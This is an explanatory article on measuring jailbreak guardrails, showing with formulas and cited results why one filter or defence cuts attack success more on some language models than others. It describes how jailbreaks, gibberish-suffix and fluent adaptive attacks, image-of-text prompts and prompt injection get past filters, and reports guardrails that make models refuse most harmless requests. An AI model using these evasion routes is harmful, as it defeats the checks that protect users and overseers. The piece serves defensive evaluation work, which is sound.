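# Why the same guardrail protects some language models more than others

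## What guardrails do and how their protection is measured

A guardrail is a component that developers put around a large language model to stop harmful requests or harmful answers without retraining the model. Developers add guardrails because a model's own training to refuse is imperfect, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. A guardrail that works on one model often doesn't work as well on another. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a defence called PriorityGoal, which adds a written safety instruction to the prompt. It cut the share of unsafe requests that a DeepSeek model accepted from 18% to 7.5%, but raised the share that a Llama model accepted from 7.5% to about 26%.

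### Two places where a harmful request can fail

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines an attack on a guarded system as successful if and only if the guardrail allows it and the target model, which is the model the guardrail protects, still produces a harmful answer. When the guardrail blocks an attack, the system sends a stock refusal instead of the model's answer.

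A user who gets a refusal can't easily tell whether the guardrail or the target model produced it, and a table of results usually doesn't show this either. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, distinguished the two kinds of refusal by counting the guardrail's stock refusals, whose exact wording an evaluator knows. In one test, they sent 100 harmful requests disguised as coding tasks. The guardrail, a safety classifier named WildGuard, blocked 28, and the target model refused 34 of the 72 that got through. The guardrail therefore produced fewer than half of the 62 refusals that a reader would have credited to it.

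The same team also sent requests as pictures of text, which a text-only guardrail never receives. Two such guardrails blocked none of them. With Qwen3-VL-8B, 4% of the attacks succeeded when a guardrail was present and 6% when there was none, because the model refused most of the requests by itself. Pixtral-12B answers such requests readily, and 59% and 61% succeeded with the two guardrails, compared with 60% with none. Someone who saw only the success rates with guardrails would have rated the guardrails excellent on Qwen and useless on Pixtral, so such a rate is little evidence of how well a guardrail works unless the rate without it is also reported.

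### Sorting guardrails by what their decisions depend on

Surveys tend to sort guardrails by whether they act before the model runs, while it runs, or after it has answered. To explain why protection differs between models, it is more useful to sort guardrails by whether their decision on a given prompt could change if someone replaced the target model.

A prompt-only filter decides whether to block a prompt from its text alone, without using the target model. The simplest kind is a keyword list, which blocks prompts that contain certain words or patterns. A token-anomaly statistic flags unusual strings without using any language model. A guard model is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard are common examples, and both can classify prompts. Erase-and-Check deletes progressively longer stretches from the end of a prompt, runs a safety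 filter on each remainder, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Perplexity filters are harder to classify because only some of them depend on the target model. They use a language model to score how improbable a text is and block any text that scores above a threshold, since the strings that automated attacks append to a request are often gibberish. A windowed version scores short stretches of the prompt separately. If a fixed reference model does the scoring, the filter is prompt-only. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) instead had each target model score the prompts against its own threshold. The share of ordinary instructions that passed ranged from 89% with Vicuna to 97% with Falcon.

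Response checks examine the target's answer before the user sees it. A guard model can also be used for this. Its rule is the same for every target, but targets answer the same prompt differently, so its decision can change with the target. In Self-Exam, the target examines its own answer, so both the answer and the examiner change from one target to another. Sequential monitors recheck the whole conversation after every turn and halt it once enough signs of harm have accumulated. A monitor that reads only the user's turns is prompt-only, while one that also reads the target's replies depends on the target.

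A probe is a small classifier that reads the target model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Developers need access to those activations to build a probe, and they have to train a new one for each model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) fitted an early-layer probe to each of two models and tested both models on the same 100 plainly worded harmful requests. The probe blocked 21 of the requests on Vicuna-7B and 44 on Llama-2-7B.

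Prompt-changing defences rewrite, perturb or add to the prompt and then let the target answer. Most of them block nothing and rely on the target to refuse, so their effect can vary from one target to another. The table lists the ones that appear most often in comparisons. Its descriptions of the smoothing methods follow *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of defences on locally run models.

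| Defence | What it does |
|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | Reminds the target to answer responsibly, in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text) |
| PriorityGoal | Adds an instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness |
| Refusal priming | Uses a fixed system prompt to make a refusal a likelier opening for the reply |
| In-Context Defence (ICD) | Adds examples of safe replies to the prompt |
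| Intention Analysis (IA) | Has the target work out what the user is after before it replies |
| Self-Defend | Has a model review the request for danger before the target replies |
| Paraphrase | Has a language model reword the prompt; Self-Paraphrase is a variant |
| Retokenisation | Splits words into different units from the ones the target normally reads |
| SmoothLLM | Makes several copies of the prompt with random character changes, gets an answer to each, and goes by the majority |
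| Semantic Smoothing | Does the same with paraphrases, summaries and other rewrites that keep the meaning |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides random words, has the target fill the gaps, and takes a vote over several such copies |

Some of these changes do not depend on the target. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase the requests, so every target in their test received the same kind of rewording, though each could still respond to it differently.

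Agents, which are language models that use tools and read outside material, also need protection against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent treats them as orders. Detectors reject the whole input if it looks suspicious. Defensive prompts add text that specifies what the agent should obey. For example, sandwich prompting repeats the user's instruction after the outside material. PromptArmor uses a commercial language model to find the injected text so that the system can remove it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DataFilter, a small model trained to read the user's instruction together with the outside material and delete what looks like an injection.

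DataFilter's developers call it model-agnostic, meaning that neither building nor deploying it depends on the model it protects. Its protection can still vary between agents, because even when it deletes the same words for all of them, they can differ in how readily they follow an injection it missed.

### What the figures mean

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful response. The baseline ASR is the rate without the guardrail and the residual ASR is the rate with it. Two figures for the guardrail's benefit follow:

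absolute reduction = baseline ASR − residual ASR

relative reduction = (baseline ASR − residual ASR) / baseline ASR

Suppose that 100 attack prompts get 40 harmful answers from an unprotected model and 10 from the same model behind a guardrail. The baseline attack success rate (ASR) is 40% and the residual ASR is 10%. The absolute reduction is 30 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 30/40, or 75%. If the guardrail also blocks 6 of 200 harmless requests, its false-block rate is 3%. Both reductions are negative if a guardrail raises the ASR. If the unprotected model already refuses every attack, the absolute reduction cannot be above zero, and the relative reduction is undefined because the baseline ASR is zero.

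ASR measures the whole system. To measure the guardrail alone, Wang, Ji and colleagues also report a pass-guardrail rate, the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through. For a prompt-only filter and a given list of prompts, this rate is the same whichever model the filter protects, while the residual ASR also depends on how each model responds to the prompts that pass.

A guardrail's measured effect on ordinary users also depends on which refusals are counted. Alotaibi and Ahmed count a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether the guardrail or the model refused it. By that count, their token-anomaly statistic had a rate of 8% on 100 harmless prompts, although it blocked none of them, because the unprotected model already refused 8. Refusal priming is not designed to block prompts, but refusals of the same prompts rose to 39% once it was in place. A false-block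 rate, which counts only the harmless prompts that the guardrail itself blocks, would have been zero for both. For a defence that changes the prompt, the more useful measure is therefore the increase in refusals over the unprotected model.

All of these rates except the block counts depend on a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether a response is harmful. The benchmark *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) used a simple rule, a search for typical refusal phrases. This takes little computation, but it can count a reply as a successful attack because it lacks such a phrase, even if the reply is useless to the attacker. Most recent work uses a language model as the judge, sometimes with people checking a sample. Pratap and colleagues, for instance, used Llama Guard and had three annotators check some of its labels.

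Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how far such a judge can be trusted. When their judge rated the same response twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of pairs. A second model from another developer gave the same verdict as the first on 78% to 87% of sampled responses from the Vicuna target. Their judge also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, most of which the second model then labelled harmful. Counting these as safe would have lowered the measured ASR by 7 to 9 points per defence under their strongest attack. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses by hand, mostly hard cases, and found 494 harmful, while the automated judges labelled 402 harmful. Errors of this size could easily produce a difference of a few points between two models, though they don't threaten the finding that a guardrail stops nearly everything.

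The evaluator's choice of text to give the guardrail can also distort a measurement. In the coding-task test, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 prompts when it was given the attacker's disguised text. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues gave it the plain request behind each disguise, it blocked 98. A deployed guardrail never receives that plain request, but the researchers found that several published test programs cannot keep the two texts separate.

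### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack set is a list of prompts that the evaluator replays unchanged against every system. Pratap and colleagues used one, with 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place. Fixed sets make results much easier to compare, because every model and guardrail faces the same prompts. They can also be enough to show that a defence fails, since there is little need for stronger attacks if publicly circulating prompts get through. Blocking those prompts is much weaker evidence that a defence works.

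An adaptive attacker rewrites prompts against the defended system until one gets through. The protection measured for a perplexity filter can depend heavily on how the attacker does this. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested an automated attack that aimed for natural-looking text as well as a harmful answer. At the strongest setting for natural-looking text that still left the attack working, only about 20% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. They concluded that the filter would be hard to evade with the optimisers then available, but added that better ones might come. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a search that builds its prompts from fluent sentences. Their windowed filter blocked all 100 prompts that carried a gibberish suffix and none of the 100 fluent ones.

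Adaptive tests make it harder to compare models, though. The attacker ends up with a different list of prompts for each system, so even a filter that checks only the prompt can show different pass rates in front of two models. Comparisons with an undefended baseline are also affected. Alotaibi and Ahmed started each search against a defended model from the prompts found in the search against the undefended one, then searched further, so the defended model faced more attacking effort. The ASR was 75% with refusal priming and 74% for the undefended model, and they do not treat this as evidence that the defence helped the attacker.

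## How one filter can protect two models unequally

A prompt-only filter blocks the same prompts on a fixed list whichever model it protects, but models differ in which prompts on that list they would answer. The filter helps a model only to the extent that it blocks prompts the model would otherwise have answered.

### The identity

Two yes-or-no facts determine what happens to each prompt. Let c be 1 if the model would comply with it, meaning that without a filter it would give an answer the judge counts as harmful, and 0 if not. Let f be 1 if the filter blocks the prompt and 0 if it lets the prompt through. An attack on the guarded system succeeds only when c = 1 and f = 0. If Pr stands for a share of the prompts on the list, then

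baseline ASR = Pr(c = 1)

residual ASR = Pr(c = 1, f = 0)

The filter blocks some of the prompts that the model would answer and misses the rest. Subtracting the residual from the baseline therefore leaves the blocked ones:

absolute reduction = Pr(c = 1, f = 1)

Dividing by the baseline gives

relative reduction = Pr(c = 1, f = 1) / Pr(c = 1) = Pr(f = 1 given c = 1)

So the relative reduction is the filter's block rate among the prompts to which this model is vulnerable. The filter's overall block rate, Pr(f = 1), also counts prompts that the model would have refused, and it appears in none of the four formulas. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a count of a guardrail's blocks, which describes a system's refusals, from the harm the system prevents.

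Many models sample their answers, so they may comply with a prompt on one run and refuse it on the next. For these models, c is the probability that the model complies with a given prompt, and the formulas hold for averages over runs.

### Three models behind one filter

Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 100 attack prompts, and three models would answer different subsets of the 100.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
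|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the model would answer | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Of those, prompts the filter blocks | 35 | 10 | 4 |
| Residual ASR | 15% | 40% | 1% |
| Absolute reduction | 35 points | 10 points | 4 points |
| Relative reduction | 70% | 20% | 80% |

Models A and B have the same baseline and the same filter. With A, 35 of the 40 blocks stop an attack that would have worked, compared with only 10 of 40 with B. The other 30 blocks make no difference because B would have refused those prompts anyway.

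The filter achieves its largest relative reduction on model C but its smallest absolute reduction. The relative figure measures how well the filter's blocks match a model's weaknesses, while the absolute figure measures how many attacks it stops. C's 80% is also sensitive to small changes because it is based on only five prompts, and it would drop to 60% if the filter missed one more. Residual ASR is a better measure for choosing between the three guarded models.

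If the filter's blocks had nothing to do with what a model would answer, every model would get a relative reduction of about 40%, the overall block rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for departures from this, which they wrote for two safeguards that receive the same input. It also works if the model's own tendency to refuse is treated as one of the safeguards. Let a be the share of prompts the model would answer, s the share the filter lets through, and ρ the correlation between these two kinds of failure:

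residual ASR = a·s + ρ·√(a(1 − a)·s(1 − s))

For models A and B, a·s is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. A's residual of 15% implies a correlation of about −0.61, so the filter tends to work where A fails. B's residual of 40% implies a correlation of about +0.41, so the filter and B tend to fail together. The correlation for model C is only −0.19, although C has the highest relative reduction. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing raw correlations between pairs whose failure rates differ. This matters for C because even a filter that caught all five of its vulnerable prompts would reach only −0.28.

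### The same pattern in measured data

In their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues tested two real models much like A and B. They sent Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had written and shared. Llama Guard, checking only the prompts, let 56.3% through to each model. The attack success rate fell from 47.4% to 19.4% on Vicuna, but only from 7.8% to 6.2% on Llama-3.

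Llama Guard blocked 280 of the 474 prompts that Vicuna would have answered, a relative reduction of 59%. It blocked 16 of the 78 that Llama-3 would have answered, or 21%. If blocking had been unrelated to whether a model would answer, the filter would have caught about 44% of each group, which is 34 of Llama-3's 78. The lower baseline therefore explains only part of the small gain on Llama-3, because the filter also did worse than its average on the prompts that got past Llama-3's training.

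A filter could protect two models unequally if it and the better-trained model recognise the same signs of danger. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. Attacks succeeded less often on the two Llama models, but they found that the successful ones tended to be stealthier and to pass filters more often. Their tables support this finding only weakly. The pass rates cover failed attacks as well as successful ones, and for most filters a pass requires that the filter flag neither the prompt nor the response. Since a refusal is unlikely to be flagged, a model that refuses more can have a higher pass rate even if the filter is just as good at spotting the attacks that work. The detection rate among successful attacks would settle the question, but they plot it only for Mistral-7B.

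A filter's blocks can also overlap completely with the model's own refusals. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guardrails that work on encrypted prompts, includes a test of JBShield, a detector that reads the target model's internal states. JBShield blocked 28% of the prompts from an attack that appends an optimised string to each request, but the ASR was 13% with or without it. If the model's responses were otherwise unchanged, JBShield blocked only prompts that the model would have refused.

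### Why large differences need a filter with gaps

Every successful attack on the guarded system is a prompt that the filter let through. Hence

residual ASR ≤ Pr(f = 0)

If a filter blocks 97% of the prompts on a list, the attack success rate (ASR) on that list is at most 3% for any model, however readily the model complies. The ASRs of two models behind the filter therefore can't differ by more than 3 percentage points.

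WildGuard let through 3.3% of the 1,000 prompts in Wang and colleagues' test. With the filter in place, attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time on Llama-3 and 0.7% on Vicuna, although the two models' success rates without it were almost 40 points apart. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), an attack that disguises requests as code succeeded about 60% of the time without a filter. When a second copy of the target model served as the filter, it let 2.09% of those prompts through and the success rate fell to about 1%, so a model can recognise an attack when asked to classify it, even if it would otherwise comply with it.

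Closing a gap in guardrail coverage can also leave different models about equally protected. In Zhang and colleagues' test with pictures of text, the ASRs for Qwen3-VL-8B and Pixtral-12B were more than 50 percentage points apart behind text-only guardrails, but were 0% and 2% behind a guardrail that can read images.

An evaluator can calculate this limit before choosing a target model because it depends only on the filter's decisions. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that the Jev filter blocked 517 of 520 harmful prompts from one public list and 181 of 200 from another. No model behind this filter could therefore answer more than 3 prompts from the first list or 19 from the second. Without the filter, the target model answered 349 from the first list and 178 from the second.

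Even when a filter keeps residual ASR low for every model, the relative reduction can differ between models. If a filter blocks 97 of 100 prompts, a model that would answer 50 of the 100 without it gets a relative reduction of at least 94%. A model that would answer only three could get no reduction, if those are the three prompts the filter misses, though its residual ASR would still be only 3%.

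The limit also applies only to the prompts used to measure the filter. WildGuard let through about 80% of 315 harmful prompts written in Bengali. With the filter, the attack success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.7% on Vicuna and stayed at 4.4% on Llama-3. The filter helped only Vicuna in this test, but Llama-3 answered only about 14 of the prompts, so the lack of any reduction could easily be due to chance.

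The limit applies to each prompt separately, so an attacker who can keep trying gets more chances. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 46% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so this figure only illustrates how quickly a small gap can matter.

### Why a filter that only blocks cannot raise the ASR

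Without the filter, prompt number i contributes cᵢ to the count of successful attacks. With the filter it contributes cᵢ(1 − fᵢ). Since fᵢ is either 0 or 1, the second quantity is never larger than the first, and adding up over all prompts gives

residual ASR ≤ baseline ASR

Blocking a prompt can only reduce the number of successful attacks or leave it unchanged. The argument holds only if the prompts and the model's responses stay the same, the filter passes on unblocked prompts unaltered, and the judge counts the stock refusal as harmless.

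Wang and colleagues' results fit this. They tested seven filters that read only the prompt, on two models. Six of the attacks used prompts that stayed the same for a given model, and the attack success rate (ASR) did not exceed its baseline in any of those 84 combinations of filter, model and attack. Three other attacks searched for new prompts each time, and the ASR exceeded its baseline in 15 of those 42 combinations.

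If the evaluator generates new responses for the filtered run, the filter still cannot raise the expected ASR, but the measured ASR may rise by chance. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a comparison of seven models, used one randomly sampled response per prompt and no fixed random seed, so a second run might not give the same responses. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reusing the unprotected model's responses and substituting the stock refusal wherever the filter blocks the prompt. This doesn't work for attacks that take several turns, because a refusal at one turn can change what the attacker sends next.

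The same reasoning applies to ordinary users' harmless prompts, where a filter adds a refusal only if it blocks a prompt the model would have answered. Jev blocked 24 of 250 harmless prompts, and refusals rose from 3 to 27, so every block added a refusal. The same filter would have added fewer refusals to a model that already refused some of those 24 prompts.

### Response checks

A response check also only blocks, so the identity keeps its form. Let g be 1 when the check blocks the model's response. Then

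residual ASR = Pr(c = 1, g = 0) = baseline ASR × Pr(g = 0 given c = 1)

Because g depends on what the model wrote, a response check may protect two models unequally even if they would answer exactly the same prompts and so get identical protection from a prompt-only filter. One model's harmful answers might be explicit and easy to flag, while the other's might be vague or oddly formatted.

The overall block rate of a response check is a particularly poor guide to its quality, because there is little to block when the model refuses. Xin and colleagues tested an attack that wraps requests in nested fiction. Llama Guard flagged 87% or 88% of the prompts sent to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-7B, but 8%, 0% and 53% of their responses, respectively. Without a guardrail, the attack succeeded 5%, 0% and 62% of the time, so most of the variation in the response check's block rate reflects how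 often each model complied.

Wang and colleagues count pass rates differently for prompt filters and response checks. For a prompt filter, they count every attack that it lets through. For a response check, they count only the harmful responses that it fails to detect, so its pass rate equals the residual ASR in all their results. On the 1,000 shared jailbreak prompts with Llama-3, Llama Guard's pass rate is 56.3% as a prompt filter and 6.1% as a response check. The residual ASRs are nearly equal, at 6.2% and 6.1%, although the pass rates make the response check look far stricter. On Vicuna, the prompt filter did better, with a residual ASR of 19.4% against 25.0% for the response check.

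GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it decides, had the lowest average pass rate as a response check but a slightly lower attack success rate as a prompt filter. The difference in how Wang and colleagues count the two pass rates is enough to explain this result, though they suggest that the response check may overlap with the target's own refusals.

### Prompt-changing defences

A defence that changes the prompt can stop the model from complying, but it can also lead the model to comply with something it would have refused. Let c′ be 1 if the model complies with the changed prompt. Then

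residual ASR = baseline ASR − Pr(c = 1, c′ = 0) + Pr(c = 0, c′ = 1)

The last term, newly induced compliance, is the share of attacks that succeed only when the defence is in place. It is zero for a filter that only blocks. When this share is larger than the share of attacks the defence stops, the ASR rises, as it did on Mistral-7B when *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested paraphrasing.

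A defence can help one model and harm another even if it changes both models' responses at the same rates. Suppose it stops 40% of the attacks that would have worked and makes the model comply with 10% of the prompts it would have refused. If a model's baseline ASR is 50%, the defence removes 20 points and adds 5, so the ASR falls to 35%. If the baseline is 5%, the defence removes 2 points and adds 9.5, so the ASR rises to 12.5%. At these rates, the defence raises the ASR of any model whose baseline is below 20%, because such a model has few successful attacks to stop and many refusals that could turn into compliance.

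An evaluator who reports only the two ASRs shows only the net change. In the PriorityGoal test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the Llama model's acceptance of unsafe requests rose by about 18 points. The instruction must have made the model accept at least that share of requests after previously refusing them, and a larger share if it also made the model refuse some requests it had accepted before. Separating the two effects requires comparing the responses prompt by prompt.

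### Adaptive attackers

The identity compares the same prompts with and without the filter, but attacks that tune their prompts to the target produce a different set for each model. Wang and colleagues' perplexity filter is prompt-only because a fixed model does the scoring. It blocked 38% of the prompts that an automated attack had optimised against Llama-3 and 96% of those that the same attack had optimised against Vicuna. The ASR fell from 13% to 10% on Llama-3 and from 89% to 3% on Vicuna. Each reduction is a fair before-and-after comparison for its own model, but the difference between the reductions reflects both the different prompts and which of them each model would answer.

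An attacker who adapts to the filter changes the list again once the filter is in place. The change in ASR then has two parts:

change in ASR = −(share of the old list that the filter stops) + (gain from switching to the new list)

The first part is the absolute reduction on the old prompts, and it cannot raise the ASR. The second is the new list's success rate against the guarded system minus the old list's success rate against it. For model A, the filter stops 35 of the 50 attacks that would have worked and leaves 15. If the attacker then rewrites the 85 failed prompts until 45 of them succeed, the ASR is 60%, which is 10 points above the baseline. The ASR rises because the attacker has found better prompts. The filter has not made the model more willing to comply with any given prompt, and the attacker might have found the same prompts without the filter by searching for as long.

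## A controlled comparison of seven safeguards on two related models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the same seven guardrails on two models, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat, and attacked both in the same ways. Both come from the same Llama 2 base model, but Llama-2-7b-chat refuses far more readily. The models are small and date from 2023, so the results may not carry over to current models. The comparison is still useful because the two models differ in so few ways.

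### The set-up

The harmful requests were the 100 in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that also has 100 matching harmless requests. Five of the guardrails can block a prompt: a windowed perplexity filter, a token-anomaly statistic, a guard model (the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3), and two probes, one on an early layer of the target model and one on a middle layer. The other two are refusal priming and a perturbation aggregator, a form of SmoothLLM that sorts the target's answers into refusals and non-refusals and returns one from the larger group.

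Alotaibi and Ahmed used three kinds of attack. The plain attack is the harmful request by itself, and the suffix attack adds the same string of gibberish to every request. The fluent attack searches for a natural-looking prompt separately for each request, guardrail and model. They ran each search three times with different random seeds, which gives 300 attempts per guardrail.

They retrained both probes for Llama-2, so a change in a probe's block rate could come from the retraining as well as from the model.

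The researchers describe the perplexity filter as scoring prompts with the target model's own likelihoods, but they later count it among the guardrails that never consult the model. The block rates would probably be the same either way. An earlier version of the study, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), gives average scores of about 4.5 for fluent prompts and 13.6 for prompts with a gibberish suffix. The threshold was about 6.5 when they set it on outside data, so a modest change in the scores wouldn't move either kind of prompt across it.

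### Which block rates changed with the model

The table gives the percentage of the 100 requests that each guardrail blocked.

| Guardrail | Vicuna, fluent | Vicuna, suffix | Vicuna, plain | Llama-2, fluent | Llama-2, suffix | Llama-2, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard model | 96 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
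| Middle-layer probe | 0 | 22 | 89 | 49 | 93 | 94 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 44 |

The first three guardrails have the same rates on both models. Alotaibi and Ahmed say this is because these guardrails inspect only the prompt. That explains the plain column, where both models received the same text. It doesn't fully explain the guard model's rates, because in the fluent attack a prompt had to pass the guard's checks on both the prompt itself and the target's answer. But with rates this close to 100%, there was little room for a difference to appear.

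The middle-layer probe catches plain requests about equally well on both models. Adding the gibberish suffix cut its block rate from 89% to 22% on Vicuna but hardly changed it on Llama-2. One possible reason is that the suffix, which raised the attack success rate on Vicuna from 7% to 32%, disturbs Llama-2's internal state less than Vicuna's. Alternatively, the retrained probe might be more robust.

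The early-layer probe's rise from 21% to 44% is harder to interpret because the probe may not be detecting harm at all. The Vicuna version scored 0.64 at separating harmful from harmless requests but 0.87 at separating two collections of harmless text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the probe largely detects topic.

Unlike the other columns, the fluent columns measure whether a search can find a way past the guardrail for each request. The search keeps blocked prompts to develop them further, but it succeeds only when a prompt gets through, so a block rate of 0% means that it succeeded for every request. On Vicuna, fluent prompts scored an average of 66 points lower on the middle-layer probe than the plain requests did, and even the highest-scoring one fell below the threshold.

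The search failed to get past the probe on Llama-2 for about half the requests (49%). Alotaibi and Ahmed looked at 48 such requests and found that the search had succeeded on only one of them when Llama-2 was undefended. They attribute the higher block rate to the attacker's difficulty with Llama-2 and do not count it as a success for the probe.

The token-anomaly statistic also gave different results on the two models in a further test, although the table shows 0% for both. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight searches on each model, one against each guardrail and one against the undefended model, and ran every guardrail on all 800 prompts per model. The statistic blocked 7 prompts on Vicuna and 295 on Llama-2. Because the statistic depends only on the text, the searches on Llama-2 must have produced stranger prompts. The table shows 0% for both models because searches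 against the statistic itself avoided such prompts.

### Blocks that stopped an attack and blocks that did not

Every guardrail was tested on the same prompts for a given model, so the results show both how many prompts each one blocked and how many successful attacks it prevented. On Vicuna, the middle-layer probe blocked only 30 of the 800 prompts, but the attack success rate fell from 73.5% to 71.1%, so about 19 of the 30 would have worked. On Llama-2, the probe blocked 514 of the 800 but barely changed the attack success rate, because Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of them anyway.

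For Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed report the correlation between the outcomes with and without each guardrail, where 1 means that the guardrail changed no outcome. It was 0.965 for the probe and 0.520 for the token-anomaly statistic. These figures can be turned into rough reductions. If a guardrail only blocks, every attack that succeeds with it would also have succeeded without it. With b for the baseline ASR, r for the residual ASR and φ for the correlation, it follows that

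φ² = [r / (1 − r)] / [b / (1 − b)]

The formula reproduces the reported Vicuna figures. The reported figures don't include a Llama-2 baseline for all 800 prompts, but the baseline was 15% on one of the eight sets and 42% on another. Across that range, the formula gives a relative reduction of 4% to 6% for the probe and 61% to 70% for the statistic. The statistic therefore prevented many more attacks with 295 blocks than the probe did with 514. An attacker who knew about the statistic could still get past it every time.

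The middle-layer probe blocked 89 plain requests to Vicuna and the early-layer probe blocked 21, but each reduced the number of harmful answers from 7 to 3. Vicuna refuses most plain requests on its own, so most of the middle-layer probe's extra blocks prevented no harmful answers.

### Attack success rates

The next table gives the attack success rate with each guardrail in place, in percent.

| Guardrail | Vicuna, plain | Vicuna, suffix | Vicuna, fluent | Llama-2, fluent |
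|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 32 | 74 | 15 |
| Perplexity filter | 7 | 0 | 72 | 18 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 32 | 74 | at most 15 |
| Guard model | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle-layer probe | 3 | 29 | 73 | 30 |
| Early-layer probe | 3 | 32 | 75 | 16 |
| Refusal priming | 3 | 13 | 75 | 5 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 3 | 5 | 65 | 50 |

The guard model cut the success rate of fluent attacks by more than 90% on both Vicuna and Llama-2. The drop was 71 percentage points on Vicuna but 13 on Llama-2, mostly because far fewer attacks succeeded on Llama-2 without the guard model.

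Refusal priming is a clearer case of unequal protection. Against fluent attacks, it had no measurable effect on Vicuna but cut successful attacks on Llama-2 from 44 to 16 out of 300. This drop is probably not due to chance, especially since the searches against defended models were longer, which would tend to produce more successes. Priming did help Vicuna against the suffix attack, reducing the ASR from 32% to 13%. The fluent search had made Vicuna almost certain to open its reply with a compliant phrase, but was much less successful at this with Llama-2. A system prompt that makes refusals more likely may help only when the attack has left the model some chance of refusing.

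The extra searching also explains how the ASR on Llama-2 could be higher with the middle-layer probe (30%) than without it (15%), even though the probe only blocks. The longer search found better prompts for the requests where it could get past the probe.

The Llama-2 figures are much less certain than the Vicuna ones. Only about 15% of attacks on the undefended model succeeded, and different runs succeeded on different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17 between the successes in pairs of runs on undefended Llama-2, compared with 0.56 to 0.66 on Vicuna. After two runs they had only the 0.50 estimate, and the third run overturned the conclusion they would have drawn from it. In the earlier version, Alotaibi and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 40% on undefended Llama-2, from one search on each of 50 requests.

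Errors by the judge add to the uncertainty. A researcher labelled responses by hand without seeing the automated verdicts or knowing which guardrail had been in place. Replacing the automated verdicts with these labels raised the fluent ASR on Vicuna by 0 to 6 points, depending on the guardrail, and several of the weaker guardrails differ from one another by about as much. On Llama-2, two automated judges agreed on at least 90% of sampled responses, mostly because nearly all the responses were refusals. Their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

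### The aggregator on identical prompts

The perturbation aggregator has the largest contrast in the table. Its ASR is 9 points below the undefended rate on Vicuna and 35 points above it on Llama-2. Both differences combine the aggregator's own effect with the effect of a different search. To separate the two, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same prompts to each model with and without the aggregator.

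| Source of the 100 prompts | Vicuna, without → with | Llama-2, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Search against the undefended model | 76% → 54% | 15% → 17% |
| Search against the aggregator | 74% → 60% | 42% → 53% |

On identical prompts, the aggregator helped Vicuna by 14 to 22 points, more than the separate searches had suggested, but did not measurably help Llama-2. The prompts found in the search against the aggregator also worked 42% of the time on Llama-2 without the aggregator, so most of the apparent harm to Llama-2 came from the prompts. The 15% baseline for Llama-2 therefore understates what this kind of attack can achieve.

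The remaining effect is an 11-point rise in harmful answers on the aggregator's own set of prompts. On that set, 23 requests got a harmful answer only with the aggregator and 12 only without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). On the other set, the counts were 11 and 9.

The aggregator could plausibly do harm through the random character changes it makes to copies of the prompt. These changes are meant to break an attack, so that most copies get refusals. If they instead break the model's tendency to refuse, most copies get compliant answers and the aggregator returns one of those. In the separate searches, Llama-2 refused 70 of 100 final prompts when undefended and 4 with the aggregator. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since the two searches ended with different prompts. The aggregator still stopped every suffix attack on Llama-2, the kind of attack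 SmoothLLM was designed for.

### Refusals of harmless requests, and all seven together

The guardrails also affected ordinary users differently on the two models. Vicuna refused 8 of the 100 harmless requests without a guardrail, 20 with the aggregator and 26 with the guard model. Llama-2 refused 50 without a guardrail. The perplexity filter and the token-anomaly statistic added no refusals to that number, but every other guardrail raised it, to between 53 and 99.

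Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran all seven guardrails together and attacked the combined system directly. The fluent attack succeeded 2% of the time on Vicuna and in none of 300 attempts on Llama-2. But the combined system also refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests on Vicuna and all 100 on Llama-2, so it would be useless in practice. The guard model alone had already reduced the attack success rate to 3% on Vicuna and 1% on Llama-2.

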